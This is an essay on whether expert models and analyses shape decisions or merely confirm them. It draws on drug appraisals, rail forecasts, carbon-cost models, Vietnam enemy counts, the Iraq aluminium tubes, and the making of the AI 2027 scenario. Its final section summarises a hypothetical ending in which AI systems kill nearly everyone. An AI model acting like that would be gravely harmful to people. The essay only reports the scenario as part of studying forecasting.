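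These paired designs measure a gap without showing which side is right. A panel asked to look for problems may find too many, and assessors working for a public payer may prefer caution. Saluja and colleagues think a consistent bias against manufacturers is unlikely, because the panellists were academics independent of both sides and different people reviewed different drugs. Their argument is reasonable, but only patients' later survival could settle the question, and Latimer and Adler say NICE rarely goes back to check the extrapolations comprehensively.

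Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sell competing vaccines that protect infants against pneumococcal disease. *Appropriateness of strategy comparisons in cost-effectiveness analyses of infant pneumococcal vaccination* (Scheffer, Coffeng and O’Mahony, 2023) reviewed 29 studies from rich countries. Among the studies that compared the two vaccines, all 11 funded by Pfizer favored Pfizer's, and nine of the ten funded by GSK favored GSK's. Twenty-one of the 29 studies left out at least one relevant alternative without a good reason.

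Someone who knew only who sponsored each study could have guessed 20 of those 21 conclusions. If a Pfizer-funded study would favour Pfizer's vaccine whether or not it is the better buy, its conclusion has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence about which vaccine to buy. The studies covered 20 countries, where prices and strains of the disease differ, so each company may sometimes have been right. But these differences could explain the whole pattern only if the companies had predicted which countries would favour their vaccines and chosen to study those, which seems unlikely.

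Still, the Canadian reviews give a reason to welcome a model from an interested party. The manufacturer was unlikely to submit a model that made its drug look bad, so the model's headline ratio deserves little weight. But once the panel has the working model, it can shorten the time span or change the survival curve and see how the ratio changes. The company built the model to confirm its case, but the payer can use it to find out how much that case depends on patients living another 30 years. What the payer learns may not change its decision. Saluja and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no significant relationship between the flaws panels identified and the final funding recommendations.

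### Forecast passengers and actual passengers

Researchers can eventually check traffic forecasts against actual traffic. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects*, did this for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), rail projects carried on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, and 84% of rail forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. Road traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast. Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over the 30 years of data.

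An average shortfall would reduce the mayor's 43,900 trips to about 21,300. Rail projects also cost 44.7% more to build than forecast, on average. A line that matched both averages would cost about three times as much per passenger as its promoters had promised.

In *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (2005), Flyvbjerg defends judging forecasts by first-year ridership. Promoters call this unfair because new lines need several years to attract riders. He replies that it is reasonable to test the forecast that decision-makers relied on, and that the evidence doesn't support a general allowance for slow starts. He also thinks large samples probably make forecasts look more accurate than they are, since promoters have little reason to release figures for their worst projects.

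The causes are harder to establish. Rail errors fell mostly on one side of the truth and did not shrink as methods improved, which suggests that poor data and crude methods were not the only causes. One explanation is *optimism bias*. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge their own plans too favourably even when they know that similar plans went badly. The other explanation is *strategic misrepresentation*, in which planners deliberately inflate forecasts because their projects compete for money.

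Flyvbjerg puts considerable weight on deliberate distortion, partly because sincere optimists should have learned something in 30 years. Direct testimony supports him. In *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990), the planning scholar Martin Wachs wrote that forecasters had told him they had to revise their numbers because their superiors didn't like them. But such testimony can't show how common the practice is, and sincere optimism could persist if forecasters change jobs before the line opens.

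Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that ridership can fall short of forecasts even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten cities each plan a line that would carry 35,000 passengers, and forecasters err by 10,000 in either direction equally often. Five cities get a forecast of 45,000 and five get 25,000. If the government funds only lines with forecasts above 40,000, it builds the five with the high forecasts. All five then carry 22% fewer passengers than forecast, and the underestimates are never observed because those lines aren't built. Errors of this size don't explain a shortfall of half, but larger errors would produce a larger gap, so part of the rail figure may have nothing to do with motive.

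The dispute matters less for deciding whether to believe a forecast than for deciding whom to blame. Flyvbjerg recommends *reference class forecasting*, which means adjusting a forecast using the record of similar finished projects. The adjustment is the same whether past promoters were lying, hopeful or lucky. However, similar finished projects are hard to find for an unprecedented event.

### Models that can produce almost any carbon price

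The *social cost of carbon* is the damage, in today's money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to judge climate rules. Economists estimate it with *integrated assessment models*, which convert emissions into warming, warming into economic losses, and future losses into a present value. As Metcalf and Stock (2017) describe, a US government working group based its official figure on three of these models.

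In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called such models close to useless for analysing policy. He argued that modellers have so much freedom in choosing equations and parameters that they can get almost any result they want and then present a personal opinion as science. He repeated the argument in 2017.

Two of the choices show what he meant. The first is the discount rate, which sets how much future losses count today. Damage of $1,000 a hundred years from now is worth $138 today at a rate of 2%, $52 at 3% and $7.60 at 5%. The second is the equation for damage at temperatures nobody has experienced. Suppose 2°C of warming costs 1% of world income. Then 5°C costs about 6% if damage rises with the square of temperature, and 39% if it rises with the fourth power.

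The first Trump administration used this freedom when it kept the same three models but counted only damage inside the United States and applied discount rates of up to 7%. The official estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 fell from around $50 to between $1 and $7.

A regulator can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate, because leaving carbon out of the calculation values its damage at zero. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), Pindyck wrote that the models' limits are no reason to "give up entirely" on an estimate, and that the models are useful for analysis and teaching. He preferred a simple sensitivity analysis on the main parameters to a simulation that draws from invented probability distributions. The rail agency's 59% came from such a simulation.

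It also matters who can change the choices, and when. The working group kept its discount rates, but its central estimate rose from $21 a ton in 2010 to $33 in 2013 because the modellers had released new versions. The group was using the models generatively, since a different output would have given a different official number. Pindyck's charge concerns the freedom a modeller has. An institution that fixes its inputs in advance gives up some of that freedom, although someone still has to pick the inputs.

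In *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Havranek and colleagues (2015) analysed 809 estimates from 101 studies. Estimates whose margin of error included zero seemed to be missing from the literature, more so in peer-reviewed journals than in unpublished papers. After correcting for this, they put the average between $0 and $130 per ton of carbon, or at most about $35 per ton of carbon dioxide. The analysis doesn't show whether authors withheld the missing estimates or journals rejected them. The correction is also too imprecise for a government to judge whether $33 per ton of carbon dioxide was too high.

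### Combat models

In 1980 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Models, Data, and War*. The Defense Department estimated that it spent about $250 million a year on quantitative studies. According to the report, decisions about weapons costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars were often "justified in part, or supported" by such studies. GAO wanted decision-makers to know whether they were looking at scientific fact or at somebody's judgement expressed in numbers.

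In *DOD Simulations* (1987), which examined three Army simulations, GAO suggested that the Department of Defense consider requiring a statement about validation with every simulation's results. GAO's records list the recommendation as closed and not implemented. Validation was still a problem in 1991, when Davis and Blumenthal wrote in a RAND paper that many of the department's combat models stood "on a base of sand", and that it cared far more about modelling technology than about whether the models were right.

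These are judgements by auditors and insiders. Nobody has done for combat models what Bell and colleagues did for drugs, and nobody knows how many of the studies came after the decision they supported. Hodges describes RAND analysts who changed a model until its output seemed reasonable, which shows how this could happen, but a few such stories aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

### Lead in petrol

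Analysis has sometimes greatly changed a decision. Refiners used to add lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and the lead damaged children's health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began restricting lead in petrol in the 1970s. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to cut regulation, and considered relaxing the limits. In 1985, the EPA instead cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams to 0.1.

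In between, the agency's economists had estimated in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) that the stricter limit would cost refiners about $0.6 billion in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. Most of the benefits, $5.9 billion, came from lower blood pressure in adults, which was the newest and most disputed part of the evidence. Without it, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, three times the cost, and included better health for children and lower maintenance costs for cars. *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), an issue of EPA Journal, describes another concern, that drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars designed for unleaded, which ruined their pollution controls.

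One reason to call this a generative use is that the government had started out wanting weaker limits, then moved to tighter ones. The president's budget office also reviewed major rules and, where the law allowed, expected their benefits to exceed their costs. Like the city treasurer in the rail example, it could have objected if the benefits had fallen short. But some EPA staff had wanted lead out of petrol for years, and the EPA wrote both the analysis and the rule. It's hard to know how they would have reacted to an unfavourable result. The analysts' hopes matter less here than in most cases, though, because the conclusion held after the most doubtful benefit was removed.

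The economists also benefited from better data than the rail agency, which had only two census counts. A national survey had found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. The economists could therefore estimate the effect of a further cut from one that had already happened.

That history is also an argument against relying on such analysis. The critics Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey claimed that a cost-benefit test in the 1970s would have rejected the first limits on lead, because the benefits were not yet measurable. An article published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, questioned whether the critics' case studies were fair and whether they predicted anything about future analyses. The critics are probably right that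 the early evidence would have been too weak to put a dollar value on the benefits. If so, the 1985 analysis could settle the matter only because officials had already limited lead without a cost-benefit analysis.

The lead study is also the most favourable case available. The EPA reviewed 15 of its regulatory analyses and found that they had cost about $10 million to prepare, and that improvements recommended in three of them were worth more than $10 billion, a return of 1,000 to 1. Lead accounted for $6.7 billion of the gain. The agency was assessing its own work, and it credited the analyses with the whole gain, as if nobody would have proposed the improvements otherwise. But even if only a tenth of the gain depended on the analyses, they would have returned 100 to 1.

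The fullest record is *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997), edited by Richard Morgenstern, who had directed the EPA's Office of Policy Analysis. It contains twelve case studies, on subjects including asbestos, drinking water and the ozone layer, and most of the contributors had worked on the analyses they described. Albert Nichols, who wrote the chapter on lead, had co-written the 1985 study. Contributors like him know which options the agency was considering before it had the results, which outsiders rarely do, but they also have a reason to remember their work as important. The editor chose the cases, so the book can show how an analysis influenced a decision but not how often that happens. Economists who have looked for a wider effect of such analyses on American regulation have found little evidence of one, and can't say whether agencies more often overstate a rule's benefits or its costs.

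## Intelligence analysis under a settled view

At the EPA, the office that analysed the lead rule belonged to the agency that wanted to issue it. Governments try to avoid that arrangement in intelligence by having analysts estimate the facts and other officials decide what to do about them. But analysts still have superiors and colleagues who already hold a view. The disputes over enemy strength in Vietnam and over Iraqi weapons left detailed records of how such a view can affect how analysts count and measure.

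### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam told the press that it faced about 299,000 enemy personnel and predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements. A much larger count would have embarrassed the command on both points.

Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, explains in the agency's own history of the dispute why many of its analysts thought the figure was too low. The command estimated that there were 100,000 to 120,000 irregulars (guerrillas and part-time militias). George Allen, a CIA analyst, recalled that this number went back to a rough guess his team had made in early 1962. By January 1967, the CIA's estimates office thought the documentary evidence supported a figure of 250,000 to 300,000.

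| Date | Who made the estimate | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 1966 | National estimate by all the agencies | 285,000–305,000 |
| December 1966 | Sam Adams, CIA analyst | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | Military command | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, answering the State Department | about 500,000 |
| August 1967 | Deputy commander, if militias counted | 420,000–431,000 |
| September 1967 | Compromise reached in Saigon | 249,000, militias not counted |
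| November 1967 | Special national estimate | at most 208,000, militias not counted |

The deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, warned that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from a total above 420,000. He recommended leaving the militias out of the coming national estimate. In September, George Carver of the CIA led a team to Saigon to agree on the numbers. He cabled that General William Westmoreland, the commander, seemed to have effectively ordered that the total not exceed 300,000. According to Allen, one of Westmoreland's senior civilian colleagues told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point".

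After three days, Carver gave in. The agreement put enemy forces at 249,000, listed 85,000 political cadres separately and gave no number for the militias. The first two figures add up to 334,000, so the total stayed under the ceiling only because the agreement listed them separately.

The command had included irregulars in its count while it believed they were few, but it argued for dropping the other side's militias when the evidence suggested they were many. It argued that the militias were part-timers whom nobody could count reliably, and it doubted that they mattered much in the fighting. The CIA's Saigon office replied that they did work for which the allies used uniformed, full-time troops. Either definition was defensible, so the choice was a researcher degree of freedom. With the militias left out, no evidence about them could have raised the total, so the count fails the counterfactual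 test.

The special estimate published in November gave the 208,000 figure at the front and acknowledged further back that the enemy's whole military and political organisation was considerably larger. The figure was nearly 100,000 lower than the 1966 estimate, although the two did not count the same categories. Eight days after the special estimate was published, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy's strength was steadily declining. At the end of January 1968, Communist forces attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, astonishing the American public.

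Tet doesn't prove that the higher count was right. Carver said afterwards that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that the agreed figures were roughly correct, and R. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of analysis at the time, called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy". Ford is not a neutral source, because he worked on Vietnam for the CIA during these years. His separate article *Unpopular Pessimism* describes scepticism about the war as common among the analysts who wrote the agency's estimates, so they had a settled view too. The agency also misread the approach of Tet. In December 1967 its Saigon office reported that enemy documents called for all-out coordinated attacks, but Carver told the White House that the report rested on questionable assumptions.

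The evidence that the ceiling existed is much better than the evidence for any particular count. It includes cables that both sides wrote at the time. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, told Allen in July 1967 that he privately agreed with the figure of 500,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the 300,000 figure in Saigon, admitted years later that he had never believed it.

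### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a presidential panel under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, traces that judgment mainly to an assumption the analysts already shared. As far as the inquiries could tell, no one ordered them to reach it.

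They had good reasons for the assumption. In 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that it had hidden a large programme and had been much closer to a weapon than they expected. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and analysts feared a second surprise, although at the end of 2000 they had still seen no firm sign of renewed work.

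In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from a seized shipment. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors, the parts of a gas centrifuge that spin uranium gas to enrich it. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be bodies for an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made.

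Whether the tubes suited rockets was a question that published documents could have answered. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), supported by the Army's rocket specialists, read nearly every measurement as a sign of centrifuges:

| Evidence | Reading by the CIA, DIA or Army | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alloy | Suggested nuclear use | Iraq had declared the same alloy in its rockets in 1996, and 14 countries had made rockets with it |
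| Wall thickness | Too thick for rockets | The same as in Iraq's 1996 rocket tubes |
| Strict manufacturing tolerances | Excessive for rockets | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
| Price of up to $17.50 a tube | High, so the purchase was a priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the strict tolerances |
| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | A cover story | Inspectors already knew about the rocket |

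The two main Army rocket analysts told the commission that they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. Their opinion nevertheless made the CIA more confident. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency declined in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

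Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from tubes of this width could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq's best pre-war prototype had been four or five times as productive, so one bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 of the new machines. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run so many.

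The CIA also hired contractors to test whether the tubes could survive the spinning. The first test reportedly reached 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the October estimate included the result. In January 2003, further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had confused failures of the test equipment with failures of the tubes, and the contractors supplied corrected data, which the CIA took to show that the tubes could withstand 90,000. The objection may have been right, though the Department of Energy rejected the correction. But the commission describes no similar challenge to the first, welcome result. The job applicants in the coding experiment were also better at finding a mistake when it produced an answer they didn't expect.

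### What the tubes were evidence of

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors, and many CIA and DIA analysts treated this as strong support for their view that Iraq wanted them for enrichment. But it only rules out the possibility that the tubes were useless for that purpose. To infer Iraq's purpose, an analyst has to compare how probable the order was under each explanation. An order for tubes identical to those in Iraq's existing rockets is much more likely to come from a rocket engineer than from a centrifuge designer.

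The "cover story" argument fails the same comparison. Iraq would probably have said the tubes were for rockets whether it was making rockets or hiding centrifuges. The statement therefore had a likelihood ratio near 1, and analysts should have ignored it. Some instead counted it in favour of centrifuges, which would be consistent only if they also counted the absence of a denial against centrifuges. The commission concluded that for these analysts the theory had become impossible to disprove.

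The estimate also counted the same evidence twice. Iraq's history led analysts to suspect that it had restarted its nuclear programme, which helped persuade them that the tubes were centrifuge rotors. They then presented the tubes as fresh evidence of the programme. An order for rocket bodies would have been about equally likely with or without a nuclear programme, so it should hardly have raised their confidence.

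The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could not imagine concluding that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme unless a very well-placed and reliable source had told them so. Measurements of tubes therefore could not have changed their view that it was.

The agencies' agreement was also weaker than it looked. The CIA and DIA said they would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed with the conclusion because of other purchases and reports, including one about uranium from Niger that was based on forged documents. One of its analysts later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The "most agencies" that agreed therefore included agencies that disagreed about the main piece of evidence.

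After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was that Iraq wanted them to make rockets. But they were puzzled that Iraq's rocket makers had previously accepted tubes made to looser standards, and did so again just before the war while still trying to buy better ones abroad. They attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

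### Layering

Estimates often depend on earlier estimates. The commission used *layering* to mean building one judgement on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first, and the Senate's intelligence committee had made the same criticism in 2004. The October estimate judged that Iraq had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, much of it added in the past year. The figure for the total rested largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its production capacity. The judgement about recent additions came from satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots, which analysts took to be moving chemical weapons. A later review of the images found that the trucks were not.

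If a first judgement is 70% likely to be right, and a second is 70% likely to be right if the first is, the chance that both are right is 49%. With a third such judgement, the chance that all three are right is 34%. An author who treats each judgement as established before starting on the next will report 70% for the final one.

Analysts also lost track of uncertainty when they used conclusions about one subject to judge another. A senior analyst of chemical weapons said that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had only a small chemical weapons programme. Then reports of mobile germ-weapon laboratories arrived, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Almost all the reports came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made up the laboratories.

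Analysts could misread even a measured increase. The United States more than doubled its imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts studying the images did not know how much coverage had grown. They interpreted the images as showing new activity, though much of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures.

### Were the analysts being reasonable?

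The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that the intelligence did not support the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The committee found that information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. All nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the committee approved the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

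The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose book on intelligence failures is the subject of the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, thought such inquiries made the error look too easy to avoid. Given Iraq's record of building, using and hiding weapons, the most plausible inference in 2002 was that it still had some. Better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably would not have led them to say that Iraq had disarmed. Jervis still faulted the analysts for neglecting alternative explanations and evidence against their own. He thought the investigators had done much the same, even though they already knew that Iraq did not have the weapons.

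The commission partly agrees with Jervis. It accepts that the starting hypothesis was reasonable and doubts that studying Iraq's politics more closely would have changed the conclusion, but it objects that the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Jervis is therefore persuasive about the programmes as a whole, but less so about the tubes, because analysts could have looked up the dimensions of Iraq's declared rocket in 2002, and the Department of Energy had done so.

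Jervis also thought that political pressure explained little. Foreign services had similar beliefs about Iraq, and every analyst the commission asked denied having changed a judgement under pressure. Neither point is conclusive. The foreign services' agreement was not independent, since they had exchanged reports, some from the same sources, and analysts may be poor judges of what influenced them. The analysts did say that the approaching war had led them to consider the worst case, but the estimate did not mention this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden change between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers' views had affected the analysts. Part of the change may instead have come from the tubes and Curveball's reports, which arrived in between.

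SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* records that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee later investigated this and concluded that the administration had made significant claims the intelligence did not support, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Jervis, quoted in E-International Relations' *Why Did ‘Intelligence’ Fail Britain and America in Iraq*, argues that the intelligence failure did not cause the invasion, because the administration had already decided on its policy. If he is right, the estimate was confirmatory for the president's decision, even if it was not for the people who wrote it.

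Inquiries are most reliable on matters that dated documents can settle. Such documents show who knew the rocket's dimensions and when, which agencies dissented, and that the CIA turned down the Medusa specifications a month before the estimate. They also record that earlier assessments stated that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, while the October estimate stated that it *has* them. An admission that the agencies knew less about the nuclear programme than before the Gulf War appeared only on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding it.

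Hindsight does more damage to judgements about what a competent analyst would have concluded. The Senate's staff tried to limit it by setting aside post-war discoveries, as far as they could, until they had analysed the pre-war material. That can't remove a second bias, which arises because governments investigate failures. In 1990 analysts looked for a coordinated Iraqi nuclear programme, found none and estimated that a bomb was many years away. They had underestimated the programme, the opposite of their later error. An inquiry into the 1990 error alone might have advised analysts to assume that Iraq was hiding something, as they later did. Nobody has collected the cases in which analysts read ambiguous evidence in the light of a settled view and were right, so the two inquiries cannot show how often the habit leads to error.

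### A method for resisting a favoured hypothesis

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses as columns of a table and the evidence as rows, then works along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis don't help to choose between them. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

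For the tubes, ACH would have shown that "they could be rotors" and "Iraq says they are for rockets" did not help analysts choose between centrifuges and rockets. But analysts would have entered the Army's mistaken opinion that the walls were too thick for rockets as strong evidence against rockets. Filling in the table doesn't correct a wrong entry or supply specifications that an agency has declined to get.

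Both the American and British governments have recommended analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to analysts, but researchers have found little evidence that it works. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown et al., 2004; journal version Lehner et al., 2008) reports one of the first realistic tests, which used a large body of evidence instead of the few items typical of laboratory studies. Among its fewer than 50 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those with no professional experience of analysis.

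Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work without it. Some of those using ACH skipped steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and more prone to error. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, had already reported that analysts using ACH in the same experiment were slightly less accurate than the others and gave probabilities that were less consistent with one another. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities mathematically and combining them across several people cut the error by 61%.

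Later tests were no more encouraging. Whitesmith (2019) found that in an intelligence scenario ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, and those using ACH did no better than the rest. Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that the layout may matter. Of 161 participants, those who saw the hypotheses as rows and the evidence as columns showed less bias, but the standard ACH layout did not reduce it. In a second study, most of the intelligence analysts showed no confirmation bias.

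These experiments are weak evidence about the tubes case. The participants spent a short time on an invented case and had no colleagues or published position to defend. A few researchers also wrote most of the papers, and two of the papers describe the same 50 analysts. The results therefore give more reason to doubt that filling in a table protects an analyst than to think it does harm. Fixing an analysis in advance has a better record. When researchers in medicine and psychology did this, they reported far fewer positive results. Intelligence analysts, however, can rarely know beforehand what evidence will arrive.

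### How accurate routine forecasts are

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened, a broader test of analysts' accuracy than two famous failures. The forecasts came from teams covering the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). A typical one, quoted by Mandel in an article for a general audience, put the chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months at 1 in 10, or very unlikely.

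Mandel and Barnes measured the calibration and discrimination of Canadian analysts' forecasts. Forecasts have good *calibration* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 80% of events given an 80% chance take place. They have good *discrimination* if events that happen were given higher probabilities than events that don't. An analyst who always forecasts the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated but show no discrimination. The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions.

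Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and could convert 2,013 of them into probabilities. These were again very well calibrated, and when the analysts erred, they tended to be underconfident. Easy topics did not seem to explain the result, since the reports' most important judgements were as accurate as the rest.

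This result is limited evidence about intelligence analysis in general. Barnes had worked in the secretariat whose forecasts were scored. The results leave out the 1,609 forecasts without a usable probability, and analysts may use vague wording most often when they are least sure. Inferring probabilities from words is also uncertain. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on a similar American study, found that scorers' readings of intelligence reports closely tracked their own forecasts of the same events.

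Even so, the Canadian results are good evidence that analysts can forecast accurately in ordinary conditions, which differ from those in Saigon in 1967 or Washington in 2002. An analyst who gives a war a 1 in 10 chance within six months will know by then whether it happened, and hundreds of such forecasts can be checked to see whether the probabilities are right. The analysts who judged the tubes had one question, most of their colleagues already agreed on the answer, and they could not find out whether it was right until after the invasion.

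## AI 2027: how the model and the story were made

The inquiries into Vietnam and Iraq could draw on dated cables and drafts, but for AI 2027 the best evidence is its makers' later accounts of the order of their work, plus a few dates that anyone can check.

The scenario follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which by March 2027 has a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. By the end of that year, AI is far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the companies and governments keep racing and AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and humanity survives. Five supplements published with the story cover computing power, timelines (when the superhuman coder arrives), takeoff (how fast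 AI improves after that), the goals AI systems would have, and security against theft.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had the overall vision for AI 2027. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time with him, Romeo Dean wrote the compute and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

### The date came first

The project began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, was then 2027. The team set the story in 2027 for that reason. Kokotajlo reasoned that AI systems were already good at most tasks that don't require a long series of steps, and that companies had barely begun to train them on long tasks. He also relied on a very crude early version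 of one of the two timelines models that were later published.

The other timelines model can't be the source of the date, because it extends a trend that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published in March 2025, the month before AI 2027 came out.

The team then wrote the story and the supplements in parallel for months, editing each as their views changed. Kokotajlo says that later modelling, along with some new evidence, moved his median to 2028. The team considered moving the story back by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and hardly change the implications, so they mentioned the later median in a footnote. Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, was still 2027. The median is later than the mode because forecasts like this have a long tail, as AGI could arrive decades late but not decades early.

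Kokotajlo also says the team would have rewritten the scenario if the timelines model's results had made 2027 look implausible. This answers the counterfactual test directly, but the situation never arose. The modelling did move the lead author's median by a year, and the story's timeline did not change. The published timelines model was therefore confirmatory for the choice of 2027 over 2028, though it may have been generative for the choice of 2027 over, say, 2040.

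Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and had followed the drafts, compared the timelines model to a rough sanity check in the middle of a blog post. He wasn't speaking for the team, and he suspected that any members who disagreed were confused about where their own beliefs came from. Kokotajlo thought this description was somewhat accurate but undersold the modelling.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland similarly told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts informed the story a little but mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. A member of the team estimated that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

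These are recollections by people who had a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also compared notes, so their accounts aren't independent. But an author who wanted to exaggerate the model's importance would be unlikely to say that the date came from a personal median, and the date of METR's report fits their accounts.

### Which supplements shaped the story

Kokotajlo went through the supplements one by one:

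| Supplement | What it did to the story | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | The team copied its results, from early 2024 on, straight into the story | Generative |
| AI goals | Early versions led the team to choose the goals that the story's AI systems have | Generative, but not a quantitative model |
| Security | It supported the theft of OpenBrain's model by China and informed details of cyberattacks | Mixed |
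| Takeoff | It informed which milestones appear and how much each one speeds up research | Mostly a sanity check on the overall pace |
| Timelines | It supported a date that the team had already chosen | Mostly a sanity check |

The takeoff entry is the least certain. The team had used a simplified version of researcher Tom Davidson's older takeoff model for a practice scenario that they later dropped. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an early version of their own takeoff model might have changed the story's pace significantly, but they couldn't remember for sure.

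Lifland explained the difference between compute and timelines to Filan. Compute numbers are easy to change after a story is written, usually without affecting much else, but moving superhuman AI from 2027 to 2029 would have meant rewriting most of the plot. So the supplements that required the least rewriting changed the story, while the timelines supplement, which bore on the story's title, needed a much stronger case to do so. This could have happened without anyone being biased.

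### The time-horizon model

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) describes two models of when the superhuman coder will arrive. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed.

The simpler model uses METR's *time horizon*. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes skilled people. A system has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best public AI system on this measure in early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

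The forecaster then has to choose:

- how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
- how fast the horizon doubles now. METR had found about 7 months over 2019–2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic used 4.5.
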